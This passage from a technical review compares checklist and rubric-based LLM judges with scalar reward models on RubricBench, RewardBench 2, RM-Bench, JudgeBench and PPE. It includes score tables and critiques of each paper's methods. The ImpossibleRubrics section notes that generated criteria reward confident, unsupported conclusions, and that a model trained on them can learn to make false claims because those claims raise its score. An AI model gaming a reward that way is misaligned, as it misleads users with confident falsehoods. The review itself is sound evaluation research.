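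There are two likely reasons. The dozen other items may outweigh the few that matter, as happened when LMUnit scored misleading answers on eight equally weighted criteria. Models probably also recover the obvious criteria, which both answers meet, but miss the ones that distinguish the answers. In the second case, deleting the extra items would not help much.

Recovering more of the human criteria does not always make a judge more accurate, because a criterion is useful if it separates the two answers, whether or not the annotators thought of it. *From Cases to Criteria* (Deng, Huang and Zhao, 2026) tested several ways of writing checklists on 230 of the RubricBench pairs. Checklists from one method, CaRG, matched the human lists less well than checklists written from the prompt alone, but the judge was more accurate with them (50.9% compared with 47.1%).

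### "Convert SQL to Mongo for all cases"

One of the paper's examples is a request for Java code that converts SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database that works quite differently. The user wants the code to "handle all the cases", which is unrealistic for a short program. Answer A is a partial converter that uses simple text patterns but claims to handle everything. Answer B says covering every case isn't feasible and offers code for a defined subset.

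The human checklist requires an answer to acknowledge that "all cases" is unrealistic, state which queries it supports and which it leaves out, and implement the logic for the supported ones. Answer A fails the first two requirements because it claims to be complete. Answer B meets all three, and the person who labeled the pair also preferred it.

The model wrote its checklist as if the request were an ordinary programming task. The checklist required a particular code structure and specific tools, such as JSqlParser, a library the user had not mentioned. It also required answers to cover "all cases". A judge using this list accepted A, which appeared to deliver what the user had asked for, and rejected B as incomplete.

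Even an accurate judge would have to mark Answer B down on that item, because the answer openly states that it does not cover all cases. Changing the weights would not help much either, because no item gives credit for honesty about an answer's limits.

The same thing happened when a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human-written checklist rewarded an answer that asked for the missing rate. The generated checklist covered the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total.

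The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, but the safety results show it more systematically. On about 80 safety pairs, judges scored 25% to 39% with self-generated checklists and 89% to 95% with human-written ones. The self-generated checklists penalized refusals, as the checklists in the RewardBench test by Viswanathan and colleagues probably did. Safety accounts for only a small part of the overall gap. Without those pairs, Gemini-3-Flash's advantage from human-written checklists falls from about 27 points to 24.

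Even with human-written checklists, judges got about 15% of the pairs wrong. In one case, the checklist required complete replacement code. The judge noted that one answer lacked it but chose that answer anyway because it explained the problem better. In another case, both answers met every item, so the judge could not use the checklist to choose between them.

### How filtering lowers the scores

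Keeping only misleading pairs can make a good predictor of human preferences look useless. Suppose that a scalar reward model ranks 95% of ordinary pairs correctly but only 45% of misleading ones, and that one pair in five is misleading. Its overall accuracy is

0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%

If researchers then discard the ordinary pairs, the same model scores 45%. Nothing about the model has changed.

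Filtering can also change which of two methods scores higher. If a checklist judge ranks 80% of both kinds of pair correctly, it scores 5 points below the reward model on all pairs but 35 points above it on the misleading ones. The reward model is then better for predicting what people will choose in ordinary use, while the checklist is better for someone worried about polished but wrong answers.

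RubricBench resembles the second test. People often prefer longer, well-organized answers, and a reward model trained on their choices will learn this preference. But in many of the benchmark's pairs, the person chose the shorter or plainer answer, and a model that has learned the general tendency will get many of these wrong.

The filtering probably also favors human checklists, because it selects pairs in which the more attractive answer fails to meet a requirement. A list of the requirements then nearly explains why the other answer won. In many everyday pairs, both answers do what the user asked, and the choice depends on tone, depth or style. Human checklists might not help much with those pairs, because the reviewers removed subjective criteria. We can't tell how well they would do, because the researchers wrote checklists only for the pairs they kept.

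This kind of filtering also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 5% of the labels in a dataset are wrong, and that the better answer is the longer one 70% of the time. If we keep only the pairs in which the rejected answer is longer, we keep 70% of the wrongly labeled pairs but only 30% of the correctly labeled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises to about 11%. The problem can't be severe on RubricBench, since people using the human checklists agreed with 92% of the labels in the sample.

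### A newer scalar reward model on the same pairs

The RubricBench paper compared reward models from 2024 with judges as recent as Gemini-3-Pro. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a fairer test with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar reward model from July 2025. It scored 61.0% on RubricBench, 11 points more than ArmoRM. GPT-5.4 scored 60.3% with its own checklists and 61.1% without any. Skywork's score and GPT-5.4's two scores are too close to tell apart on 1,147 pairs.

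So a scalar reward model with 8 billion parameters did as well as a much larger judge with generated checklists, even on pairs selected to be misleading. But the two made different mistakes. Skywork did better on chat (63.0% vs 55.9%) and safety (77.5% vs 51.2%), while GPT-5.4 with its checklists did better on science and maths (65.6% vs 58.0%) and code (60.1% vs 52.0%).

Skywork's score may be unreliable because RubricBench reuses public datasets, and the model may have seen some of the same pairs in training. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping examples from their own method's training data but could not do the same for a model that was already trained.

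They also tested Skywork and GPT-OSS-120B on three general benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench. The last column is the average over 12 sections of these benchmarks, and it shows how much the results depend on the choice of pairs.

| Method | RubricBench | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (scalar) | 61.0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no checklist | 55.2 | 87.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, self-generated checklist | 59.0 | 78.5 |

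Writing a checklist raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy by 3.8 points on RubricBench but lowered it by 8.5 points on the general benchmarks. The scalar reward model's lead over the checklist judge grew from 2 points on RubricBench to almost 12 on the general benchmarks. This is much like the hypothetical example, except that the scalar reward model was ahead on both kinds of test.

A misleading style alone does not seem to be enough to make a modern reward model fail. In the hard section of RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has a more elaborate style than the correct one, Skywork scored 84.9%, compared with 68.1% for GPT-OSS-120B with its own checklists. RubricBench's other filters, such as the one for unstated requirements, probably explain part of its remaining difficulty.

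### Generated checklists and no checklist at all

Later tests on the same pairs don't support the original paper's claim that self-generated checklists consistently help a judge. Sun and colleagues tested five judges, whose average accuracy was 57.4% without a checklist and 57.3% with a self-generated one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 7.9 points, but Qwen3.5-397B lost 6.1. Deng and colleagues tested another judge, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which scored 47.0% without a checklist and 47.1% with checklists that Qwen3.7-flash had written from the prompt.

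Scores without a checklist also vary between papers. GPT-4o-mini scored 40.2% in the original tests and 56.1% in those by Sun and colleagues, who used a nearly identical prompt. Adding a checklist raised its accuracy by 6.5 points in the original tests but lowered it by 4.3 points in the later ones. The reason is unclear, though a difference in the order of the answers might explain it. Whatever the reason, a gain of a few points on RubricBench is weak evidence that a checklist helps.

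The advantage of human checklists is far more stable. Sun and colleagues' default judge scored 83.1% with them, 24 points more than with its own checklists, and Deng and colleagues found a gap of 28 points.

The gap between human-written and generated criteria also appears outside RubricBench. Deng and colleagues ran a second test, on HealthBench, where physicians wrote the criteria for answers to health questions. The good answer scored strictly higher than the bad one in 56.1% of pairs with the physicians' criteria and in 40.0% with criteria generated from the question alone. Ties counted as errors, which probably explains why even the physicians' criteria did not do better. *RubricRAG* found that criteria generated without examples matched expert ones poorly on HealthBench and on ResearchRubrics, a set of research questions.

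Access to old human checklists can close some of the gap. Deng and colleagues' own method, RubricDuo, first groups the criteria in human checklists by their underlying requirement. For example, a $100 limit on dinner and a $200 limit on a trip are both budget requirements. For a new prompt, a model drafts a checklist using relevant requirements and similar past cases, then revises each item after seeing related human criteria. If someone asks for a hotel within a total budget, a criterion from a restaurant task can lead the model to specify that the price must include all mandatory fees.

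RubricDuo raised accuracy on RubricBench from 47.1% to 53.3%, closing 22% of the gap to the human lists. On HealthBench it reached 52.0%, closing three quarters of the gap. This may be because medical questions resemble each other more than RubricBench's prompts do, so old criteria are easier to reuse.

A better model can help as much as better examples. When Deng and colleagues had the newer Qwen3.8-flash write checklists from the prompt alone, accuracy rose to 54.9%. Adding RubricDuo raised accuracy by only one more point. The new checklists covered 53% of the human criteria, up from 40%, but a smaller share of their items matched a human criterion.

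A good checklist may not need a human author. Criteria that Sun and colleagues learned from preference labels scored within 0.3 points of the human lists. But those labels gave their method information about people's choices that a model writing criteria from the prompt does not have.

### Refining criteria without human labels

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, tried to improve generated checklists without preference labels. For each prompt, their pipeline collects sample answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and a weak one, Llama-3.1-8B. It then works in three stages.

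*Choosing a draft.* GPT-5.1 writes five checklists. A smaller model marks the sample answers on every criterion, and the pipeline calculates how much more often the strong model's answers pass than the weak model's:

edge = pass rate of strong answers − pass rate of weak answers

The draft whose criteria have the highest average edge becomes the starting point.

GPT-5.1 adds useful items from the other drafts to the checklist and checks that it covers every explicit requirement in the prompt. It also writes bad answers whose flaws the list might miss. A reviewer model sees the prompt and one of these answers, but not the checklist, and points out defects. Any defect the list doesn't already cover becomes a new criterion. The pipeline repeats this review with an answer written to satisfy the whole list, to find what such an answer still lacks.

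In the pruning stage, the pipeline removes criteria that weak answers pass clearly more often than strong answers do, and criteria that an evasive answer could satisfy. It then repeats the adding and pruning stages once.

The final checklists' rankings of answers agreed with those from expert-written rubrics more closely than any competing method's did. Across four benchmarks of professional, consumer and medical tasks, the average rank correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the refined criteria of Shen and colleagues. Combining all five drafts gave a correlation of 0.402, lower than that of the final checklists, even though the combined lists had about 103 criteria per prompt and the final ones had 32.

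The method had much less effect on RubricBench. Even excluding comparisons where the two scores were close, Rubricon's checklists predicted 59.8% of the human preferences, compared with 52.4% to 59.3% for the five other generators. The standard error is 1.9 points, so Rubricon's lead over the best of the others could easily be due to chance. Tkachenko and colleagues attribute the low scores to the benchmark's deliberately difficult pairs.

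The results for Shen and colleagues' criteria support that explanation. With GPT-4o as the judge, those criteria predicted 73.7% of the ordinary human votes in PPE, one of the datasets from which RubricBench takes its pairs. On RubricBench, the same method scored 58.7% in tests by Tkachenko and colleagues and 57.6% in tests by Sun and colleagues. The three tests used different models, but the newer models were not obviously weaker, so the selection of pairs is the most likely cause of the drop.

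The edge calculation may also work poorly on these pairs. It treats whatever a strong model does more often than a weak one as a sign of quality. Strong models tend to write longer, better-organized answers, but in many RubricBench pairs the rejected answer is longer or better organized. A criterion that rewards thoroughness could therefore pass the filter and still favor the wrong answer.

### Criteria that reward unsupported claims

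The SQL example is one case of a broader problem that *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied. In its tasks, the user asks for a definite conclusion that the supplied documents cannot support, so the honest response is to explain what is missing or where the sources conflict.

Language models wrote scoring criteria for these tasks after reading the request and the documents. All the models tested sometimes wrote criteria under which an answer with an unsupported claim could score at least as high as an honest one, though the strongest models generally did so less often. These criteria typically rewarded a clear, confident conclusion because the user had asked for one. Telling the models to reward faithfulness to the evidence seemed to reduce the problem but did not eliminate it.

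Criteria that the researchers based on what the documents supported did not fail in the same test. This agrees with the RubricBench result that a judge can do well once it has the right criteria. The frequency of the failures is less certain, because the measured rate more than doubled when the researchers changed the model that judged whether claims were unsupported.

These tasks are weak evidence of how often a checklist will predict ordinary preferences, since most requests can be fulfilled and the researchers did not ask people which answers they liked. Some people might prefer the confident answer, at least until they learn it is false. The failures matter more when developers use generated criteria as a training reward. A judge that compares two existing answers makes this mistake only if one of them contains a false claim, but a model in training can learn to make false claims because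 they raise its score.

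## A large-model rubric judge against scalar reward models on four benchmarks

In most of the tests so far, the checklist's writer had not seen the two answers and often left out the point on which they differed. In *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the judge instead reads both answers before writing criteria about their differences.

Alibaba introduced OpenRS, a rubric judge, in February 2026. Using a 235-billion-parameter judge model, it averaged 89.4% on four benchmarks, about 5 points more than the best scalar reward model in the comparison, which has 8 billion parameters. But three of the benchmarks mostly test whether a judge can recognize a correct or compliant answer. On the fourth, the only one that uses people's votes, OpenRS leads by 2.7 points.

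### Writing criteria for one pair of answers

A single prompt takes the judge model through five steps:

1. Work out what the user wants.
2. List the lines that no answer may cross, such as dangerous advice, a broken explicit instruction or a wrong key fact.
3. Name one to five decisive differences between the two answers.
4. Turn these differences into weighted criteria, with the help of a general guide called the *meta-rubric*.
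5. Compare the answers on each criterion, with a score from −2 (the second answer is much better) to 2 (the first is much better).

Ordinary code then computes a weighted average of the scores. If only one answer breaks a limit from step 2, that criterion gets a score of 100 or −100, which outweighs all the other scores.

Suppose the two emails that turn down a meeting both decline clearly, but B offers a specific date while A only mentions "next week", and A is much friendlier. Declining needs no criterion because it doesn't distinguish the emails. If the date has a weight of 3 and a score of −1, and tone has a weight of 2 and a score of 2, the total is (−3 + 4) / 5 = 0.2, which narrowly favors A.

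The judge repeats the whole comparison with the answers in the opposite order. OpenRS names a winner only if both runs favor the same answer, and otherwise records a tie.

The meta-rubric covers about ten broad qualities, from accuracy and concision to empathy and a "surprise factor", so it leaves more room for taste than the human checklists in RubricBench did. Experts wrote the first version. A language model then proposed edits, and an automated search kept the versions that made the judge's verdicts agree best with human labels on a set of preference pairs. OpenRS therefore learns from human preferences through the meta-rubric, although the judge model is not trained.

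Seeing both answers also creates a risk that the judge will pick a favorite first and then write criteria to justify it. The rubric would then be more an explanation of the judge's overall verdict than the basis for it. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully rule this out.

### Where the labels come from

| Benchmark | What a method must do | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | Find the one good answer among four | Correctness checks and deliberately flawed answers |
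| RM-Bench | Prefer the correct answer whatever its style | Correct and subtly wrong answers |
| JudgeBench | Pick the correct answer to a hard question | Correct and incorrect answers |
| PPE, preference part | Predict which answer a user voted for | Votes on Chatbot Arena |

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains, which count equally towards the final score. Malik and colleagues labelled each domain differently. For Factuality, two language models had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. For Precise Instruction Following, a program checked a constraint such as avoiding the letter "u". Maths labels began with majority voting, and the team then checked every one by hand. Safety labels follow written rules about when a model should refuse, and were also checked manually. In Focus, the rejected answers respond to a slightly altered prompt, so they miss what the user asked. Ties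 has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and every right answer should score above every wrong one.

*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey, describes RM-Bench as a test of whether a method notices small changes in content and ignores style. Each question has a correct and a wrong answer, each in three versions, which makes nine pairings.

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) deliberately moved away from human preferences in *JudgeBench* because most earlier tests of judges had focused on them. The benchmark is small, with 350 pairs listed on Stanford AIMS Lab's *JudgeBench* page, so each pair counts for about 0.3 percentage points.

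According to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, PPE has 18,593 prompts in two parts, one with human votes and one with verifiable answers. The human-vote part has about 16,000 pairs in several languages. Shen and colleagues tested refined criteria on about 10,200 votes, apparently a subset of this part. Jia and colleagues used only the Chinese pairs, about 1,200 in all.

### OpenRS and Skywork-V2

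The scalar reward model in the table is Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (Skywork-V2), from July 2025. The other rows show OpenRS with six different judge models. All figures are percentages.

| Method | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE votes (Chinese) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2 (scalar, 8B) | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 | 79.6 | 84.1 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-235B | 90.7 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 82.3 | 89.4 |
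| OpenRS, GPT-OSS-120B | 85.7 | 91.7 | 93.3 | 76.6 | 86.8 |
| OpenRS, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85.8 | 92.7 | 89.4 | 78.9 | 86.7 |
| OpenRS, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.6 | 91.8 | 89.1 | 78.1 | 86.2 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-30B | 83.7 | 91.1 | 86.4 | 78.4 | 84.9 |
| OpenRS, Qwen3-8B | 75.1 | 92.4 | 89.5 | 73.5 | 82.6 |

(The paper prints an average of 84.3 for Skywork-V2, but the four scores come to 84.1.)

OpenRS has its clearest lead on JudgeBench, where all six judges beat Skywork-V2 by at least 6 points. Neither leads on RM-Bench. On RewardBench 2 the result depends on the judge, and the two smallest judges score below Skywork-V2. The paper reports 75.1% for the 8-billion-parameter judge, but that judge's six domain scores average 71.1%.

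Skywork also released a stronger, experimental version of its model, Skywork-V2-40M, trained on additional pairs whose labels it had reversed. Jia and colleagues left this version out of their comparison. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that it scores 86.5% on RewardBench 2, 96.0% on RM-Bench and 83.4% on JudgeBench. It beats every OpenRS judge on RM-Bench and trails only Qwen3-235B on RewardBench 2, by 4 points.

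The domains of RewardBench 2 show where that lead comes from.

| Domain | Skywork-V2 | Skywork-V2-40M | OpenRS, Qwen3-235B | OpenRS, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 84.6 | 87.9 | 97.0 | 80.3 |
| Precise instructions | 66.2 | 67.8 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 83.1 | 92.0 | 92.9 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 97.3 | 95.6 | 88.5 |
| Focus | 98.4 | 99.2 | 86.8 | 54.2 |
| Ties | 81.2 | 83.9 | 99.0 | 83.9 |

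The large judge is better at facts, maths and explicit constraints, but the scalar reward models score about 12 points higher on Focus, the domain closest to everyday requests for writing and advice.

Results on the Ties domain are hard to compare because the benchmark gives credit for the size of the gaps between answers' scores, while OpenRS outputs only wins, losses and ties. Excluding Ties, the large judge leads Skywork-V2 by 4.3 points and Skywork-V2-40M by 1.9.

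### Results on human votes

The 2.7-point lead on PPE comes from a single judge. The other five scored below Skywork-V2, including GPT-OSS-120B, which had the best JudgeBench score. With about 1,200 pairs, a difference of this size could be due to chance.

The test may have favored OpenRS on PPE, the only benchmark for which Jia and colleagues adapted the meta-rubric. They adapted it by studying the judge's errors on a small set of similar preferences. Without this adaptation, OpenRS scored 80.9%, only 1.3 points ahead.

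Second, the researchers marked some of the human votes as "obvious label errors" after checking them with several strong language models and human reviewers. Some votes are surely mistakes, but if the researchers excluded these pairs, they removed votes that language models tend to disagree with, which would inflate the measured accuracy of any judge built on a language model.

Third, OpenRS labeled 20.1% of the pairs as ties. Not all of these ties can have been counted as errors, because 82.3 and 20.1 add up to more than 100. If the 82.3% score excludes ties, giving half credit for each tie would lower it to 75.8%, below Skywork-V2.

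Jia and colleagues also collected 1,000 real user queries each for question answering and writing, and had people choose between two answers to each query. They describe this evaluation as unfinished, but it is the best evidence of how well OpenRS predicts human preference. With Qwen3-235B as the judge, OpenRS scored 74.4% on question answering and 82.9% on writing, compared with 64.0% and 76.3% for Skywork-V2. A different scalar reward model did best on each task, scoring 67.8% on question answering and 79.1% on writing. Giving half credit for ties would reduce the judge's lead over those models to about 1 point on question answering and erase it on writing.

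The rubric may not explain these leads. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter reward model that writes out its reasons, scored 73.1% and 84.3% on the same two sets without OpenRS. Large models that reason about an answer before judging it may handle these queries better than an 8-billion-parameter model that returns a number.

### Scalar reward models since 2024

Several comparisons in earlier sections used scalar reward models from 2024, which were much weaker than today's. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports scores for both generations. It lists the two parts of PPE separately and includes all languages.

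| Method | PPE votes | PPE correctness | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, 8B (2024) | 60.6 | 60.6 | 66.5 | 69.2 | 59.7 |
| INF-ORM, 70B (2024) | 64.2 | 64.4 | 76.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4o, holistic judge (2024) | 67.7 | 67.1 | 64.9 | 73.1 | 59.8 |
| Skywork-V2, 8B (July 2025) | 77.3 | 83.4 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Skywork-V2-40M, 8B (July 2025) | 79.8 | 87.2 | 86.5 | 96.0 | 83.4 |

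In 2024, GPT-4o without a checklist predicted human votes better than either scalar reward model. A year later, Skywork-V2, a scalar model with 8 billion parameters, scored about 10 points higher than GPT-4o without a checklist. It also scored higher than the 73.7% GPT-4o reached with Shen and colleagues' refined criteria, though the two tests may not have used the same votes.

Skywork-V2 uses the same Bradley-Terry loss as earlier reward models, so the improvement came from its training data, 26 million preference pairs selected from 40 million. The pairs came from more than 40 public sources. These may include votes from Chatbot Arena, which could make PPE a somewhat easier test for this model than for a judge that never trained on such votes.

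For each pair in that data, a language model wrote the qualities a good answer should have and a short guideline, and human annotators used these criteria to decide on the label. In a small trial, the researchers retrained an earlier reward model on labels collected in three ways. Its average score across the benchmarks rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the answers, to 72.1 when they also had the criteria, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and other tools. In a related trial, selecting the data with language models alone added only 0.1 points. Criteria can therefore improve a scalar reward model indirectly, by helping people label its training pairs more carefully.

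A revised ranking by Malik and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, puts Skywork-V2 first on RewardBench 2, ahead of LMUnit. The best general-purpose judge is Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 79.5%. Smaller trained judges were still behind in early 2026. Wizwand's *Reward Modeling on RewardBench 2 (test)* (2026), a page that collects published results, lists 76.3% for the 4-billion-parameter CE-RM in January. OpenRS's 90.7% from February is higher than all of these. The top of the ranking contains no general-purpose judge newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the ranking can't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do, with or without a rubric.

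### How much the rubric adds

Jia and colleagues did not test their judge without a rubric, so the effect of having one is unknown. They did test the system with parts removed or changed, using the 235-billion-parameter judge each time.

| Version | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | PPE votes (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full OpenRS | 90.7 | 93.0 | 91.6 | 82.3 |
| Without naming the differences first | 88.9 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 80.6 |
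| Scoring each answer separately | 86.1 | 91.1 | 90.9 | 76.2 |

Comparing the answers side by side helped most on human votes, adding 6.1 points, and least on JudgeBench, adding 0.7. A judge can mark an answer to a question with a right answer without seeing the alternative, but it is easier to decide whether an answer is pleasant or detailed enough by comparing it with another. When the 235-billion-parameter judge scored answers separately, as most checklist methods do, it predicted votes less accurately than the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-V2.

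The judge scored 1.2 to 3.1 points higher when it first named the differences between the two answers. The gain is modest, but the judge could see both answers even without this step, so it may have based its criteria on them anyway.

Results from other papers partly make up for the missing control. Yue and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the five RewardBench 2 domains other than Ties, where it averaged 57.0% without guidance and 70.5% with the best domain guides. With OpenRS, the same model averages 68.6% on those domains. The rubric procedure therefore probably helps a small judge, but no more than a good fixed guide does. However, the two tests differ in how they present the answers and count ties.

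In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B scored 85.8% on the hard section of RM-Bench with OpenRS and 68.1% with ordinary self-generated checklists. This suggests that OpenRS writes or applies its criteria much better than simpler methods do.

Qwen3-8B is also the base of one of Skywork's scalar reward models, so the two approaches can be compared at the same size. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench 2 (78.2% to 75.1%), while OpenRS scored higher on RM-Bench (92.4% to 82.6%) and JudgeBench (89.5% to 73.4%).

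The JudgeBench score is surprisingly high for such a small model. Wizwand's *Preference Prediction on JudgeBench* (2026) lists 60.9% for Qwen3-8B without a rubric, under a stricter rule that requires the judge to choose correctly in both answer orders. With OpenRS, the small judge also beat the 235-billion-parameter one on the maths questions in both JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, though it scored close to chance on precise instructions.

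One possible explanation is that the judge had access to solutions. Jia and colleagues describe the JudgeBench test as a pairwise comparison, but the README for their public code also lists prompts for checking answers against a ground truth. If the judge used these prompts, its scores on questions with right answers are not comparable with those of the reward models, which did not have the solutions. PPE votes have no ground truth to check against, and on those the small judge scored 6 points below Skywork-V2.

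A strong reasoning model may beat most scalar reward models without a rubric on questions that have right answers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* lists 86.2% on JudgeBench for OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 83.4% for Skywork-V2-40M. o3-mini's lead came from reasoning and code, while the scalar model was 12 points better on knowledge questions.

### The cost of a judgment

A scalar reward model reads each answer once and returns a number. OpenRS has a much larger model read long instructions and both answers, write an analysis with criteria and verdicts, and then repeat the process with the answers in the opposite order.

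Computation per token (a word or part of a word) is roughly proportional to the number of parameters in use. Skywork-V2 uses 8 billion, and the judge, Qwen3-235B, uses only 22 billion of its parameters for each token. If Skywork-V2 reads 1,000 tokens for each of two answers, and the judge reads and writes 5,000 tokens for each order of the answers, OpenRS needs about 14 times as much computation per pair. The gap in time is probably wider, because a model writes tokens one after another but can read many at once. The judge also has to keep all 235 billion parameters in memory.

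The judge needs more runs than a scalar reward model, and the gap grows with the number of answers. Ranking 16 answers takes 16 runs of a scalar reward model. Comparing every pair would take 120 runs of the judge, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders. For training, Jia and colleagues instead pick one answer at random and compare the other 15 with it in both orders, which takes 30 runs.

The rubric judge occupied 128 GPUs in Jia and colleagues' main training run. Scoring took 1,280 seconds of each 48-minute training step, longer than the 931 seconds the model in training needed to write the answers. Jia and colleagues say that using the judge instead of a scalar reward model adds little time, because much of the scoring can run while the model is still writing other answers. This overlap doesn't reduce the number of GPUs the judge needs.

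Training with OpenRS raised the average score on five benchmarks to 71.3, compared with 68.4 for training with a scalar reward model. Most of the gain came from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2. On the other four, the average difference was 1 point.

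## Checklist judges trained on preference labels

The rubric judge OpenRS learned from human preferences only through its general guide. Other researchers have used preference labels to choose the criteria, set their weights or train the judge. These checklist judges learn from the same kind of data as a scalar reward model. The main difference is that a checklist judge's score depends on criteria a person can read.

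### Weighting named features

An early example comes from Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They prompted a language model to grade each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as helpfulness, factual accuracy and readability. The answer's length was a 14th feature. Logistic regression on about 20,000 preference pairs then gave each feature a weight:

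P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(sum of weight × (A's grade − B's grade))

This model uses the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of grades as the score. It has 14 parameters to fit to the labels, whereas a scalar reward model has billions.

In one example, a user asked what they could create with Java. One answer explained that Java is a language for writing computer applications, and the other just said "Robots". After rescaling so that all features had the same spread, GPT-3.5's grades favored the explanation on four of the five features that the paper lists for this pair:

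| Feature | Difference in grades | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 2.26 | 0.187 | 0.42 |
| Enough detail | 0.99 | 0.235 | 0.23 |
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.246 | 0.17 |
| Attention to context | 2.36 | 0.043 | 0.10 |
| Readability | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 0.93. If the other nine features cancelled out, the model would give the explanation a 72% chance of being preferred.

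The weights are hard to interpret. With the same preference labels, readability had a weight of 0.184 when GPT-3.5 graded the answers and −0.120 when the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 did. Many of the features overlap, so the regression can shift weight from one to another without changing its predictions much.

Go and colleagues built a compositional model and a scalar reward model from Flan-T5 and the same preference data. Each model picked the best of 16 drafts, and Claude 2 compared that pick with a random draft. On one dataset, the compositional model's picks won 74.2% of the time and the scalar model's won 58.8%. On another, the figures were 58.0% and 56.4%.

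Splitting the judgment into features explains only a little of that lead. On the first dataset, Flan-T5's helpfulness grade alone had a win rate of 70.7%, while a different scalar reward model, trained on much more data, had a win rate of 82.9%. Claude 2 was used in place of human judges throughout, so these results are only indirect evidence about human preferences.

### Writing criteria from labeled pairs

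A fixed set of features can't cover requirements specific to one prompt, such as a word limit. In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) instead showed a language model a prompt, two answers and the preference label, and asked it for criteria that explained the choice. The model wrote *hard rules* for explicit requirements, such as "fewer than two paragraphs", and *principles* for general qualities, such as original expression. The same model then judged the pair using these criteria, without seeing the label. The researchers discarded the criteria if its verdict didn't match the label.

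Rubric-RM, trained on the remaining examples, consists of two models with 8 billion parameters each. One writes criteria from the prompt alone, and the other uses them to compare two answers. Rubric-RM averaged 70.1% on ten tests, compared with 57.7% for the same base model without this training and 61.7% for the best other judge of similar size.

Much of that 8.4-point lead comes from tests of instruction following. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, Rubric-RM led the same rival by only 1.8 points. It scored 67.0% there, below the 70.3% that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite scored as a holistic judge.

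The accuracy tests included no scalar reward models, although two such models supplied some of the training labels by ranking answers to science and medical prompts. Liu, Xu and colleagues compared models trained with each method, taking the scalar results from Viswanathan and colleagues. The model trained with Rubric-RM scored about 3 points higher on IFEval than the one trained with Skywork-27B. On AlpacaEval, the two scored 41.3 and 41.5 after correction for length.

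The generated rubrics also contained a lot of repetition. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) randomly deleted up to three criteria from each training example, and the retrained judge's accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points. Their own method, released in March 2026, is designed to produce shorter lists. A large model first assesses each answer separately, quoting evidence, and then turns the differences between the answers into a few criteria. A smaller model learns to do this and, like OpenRS, reads both answers before writing criteria.

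CDRRM needs little training data. With a criteria writer trained on 1,000 examples and an untrained judge, it averaged 85.6% on three benchmarks, and with 12,000 examples it averaged 86.0%. The table compares the standard version, which used 3,000 examples, with two scalar reward models from 2024. RMB is a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard part | RMB |
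|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, 70B (scalar) | 95.1 | 70.9 | 44.8 | 78.3 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B (scalar) | 92.5 | 70.1 | 46.6 | 77.0 |
| CDRRM, 8B, untrained judge | 90.4 | 86.1 | 81.1 | 80.8 |
| CDRRM, 14B, trained judge | 92.8 | 87.6 | 83.4 | 84.4 |

On the hard part of RM-Bench, where style favors the wrong answer, the older scalar models did worse than chance and CDRRM did far better. But the newer Skywork-V2 scored higher than either version of CDRRM, on that part and overall.

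Liu, Yan and colleagues also tested their 8-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B, without criteria. It scored 79.7% on RewardBench and 74.7% on RM-Bench, about 11 points below CDRRM on each. That baseline may be too low, because Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured 89.1% and 80.1% for the same model without criteria. Compared with those scores, CDRRM's gains would be about 1 point on RewardBench and 6 points on RM-Bench.

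### Learning to ignore a misleading checklist

Kawabata and Sugawara's C2, released in April 2026, trains a judge to decide whether a checklist is worth following. In a preliminary test on 300 hard RM-Bench pairs, a judge based on Qwen3-8B scored 61.0% without a checklist and 62.4% with a randomly chosen one written by the base model. It scored 74.7% with checklists that GPT-5 rated highly and 49.3% with those GPT-5 rated poorly. GPT-5's ratings partly reflected how well a checklist separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so the preference labels influenced which checklists were selected. Still, the 25-point gap shows that a checklist can strongly affect the verdict.

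To create training examples, the base model reads both answers in a labeled pair and writes 16 checklists. C2 then calculates how each one changes the judge's confidence in the preferred answer:

margin = log P(preferred answer) − log P(rejected answer)

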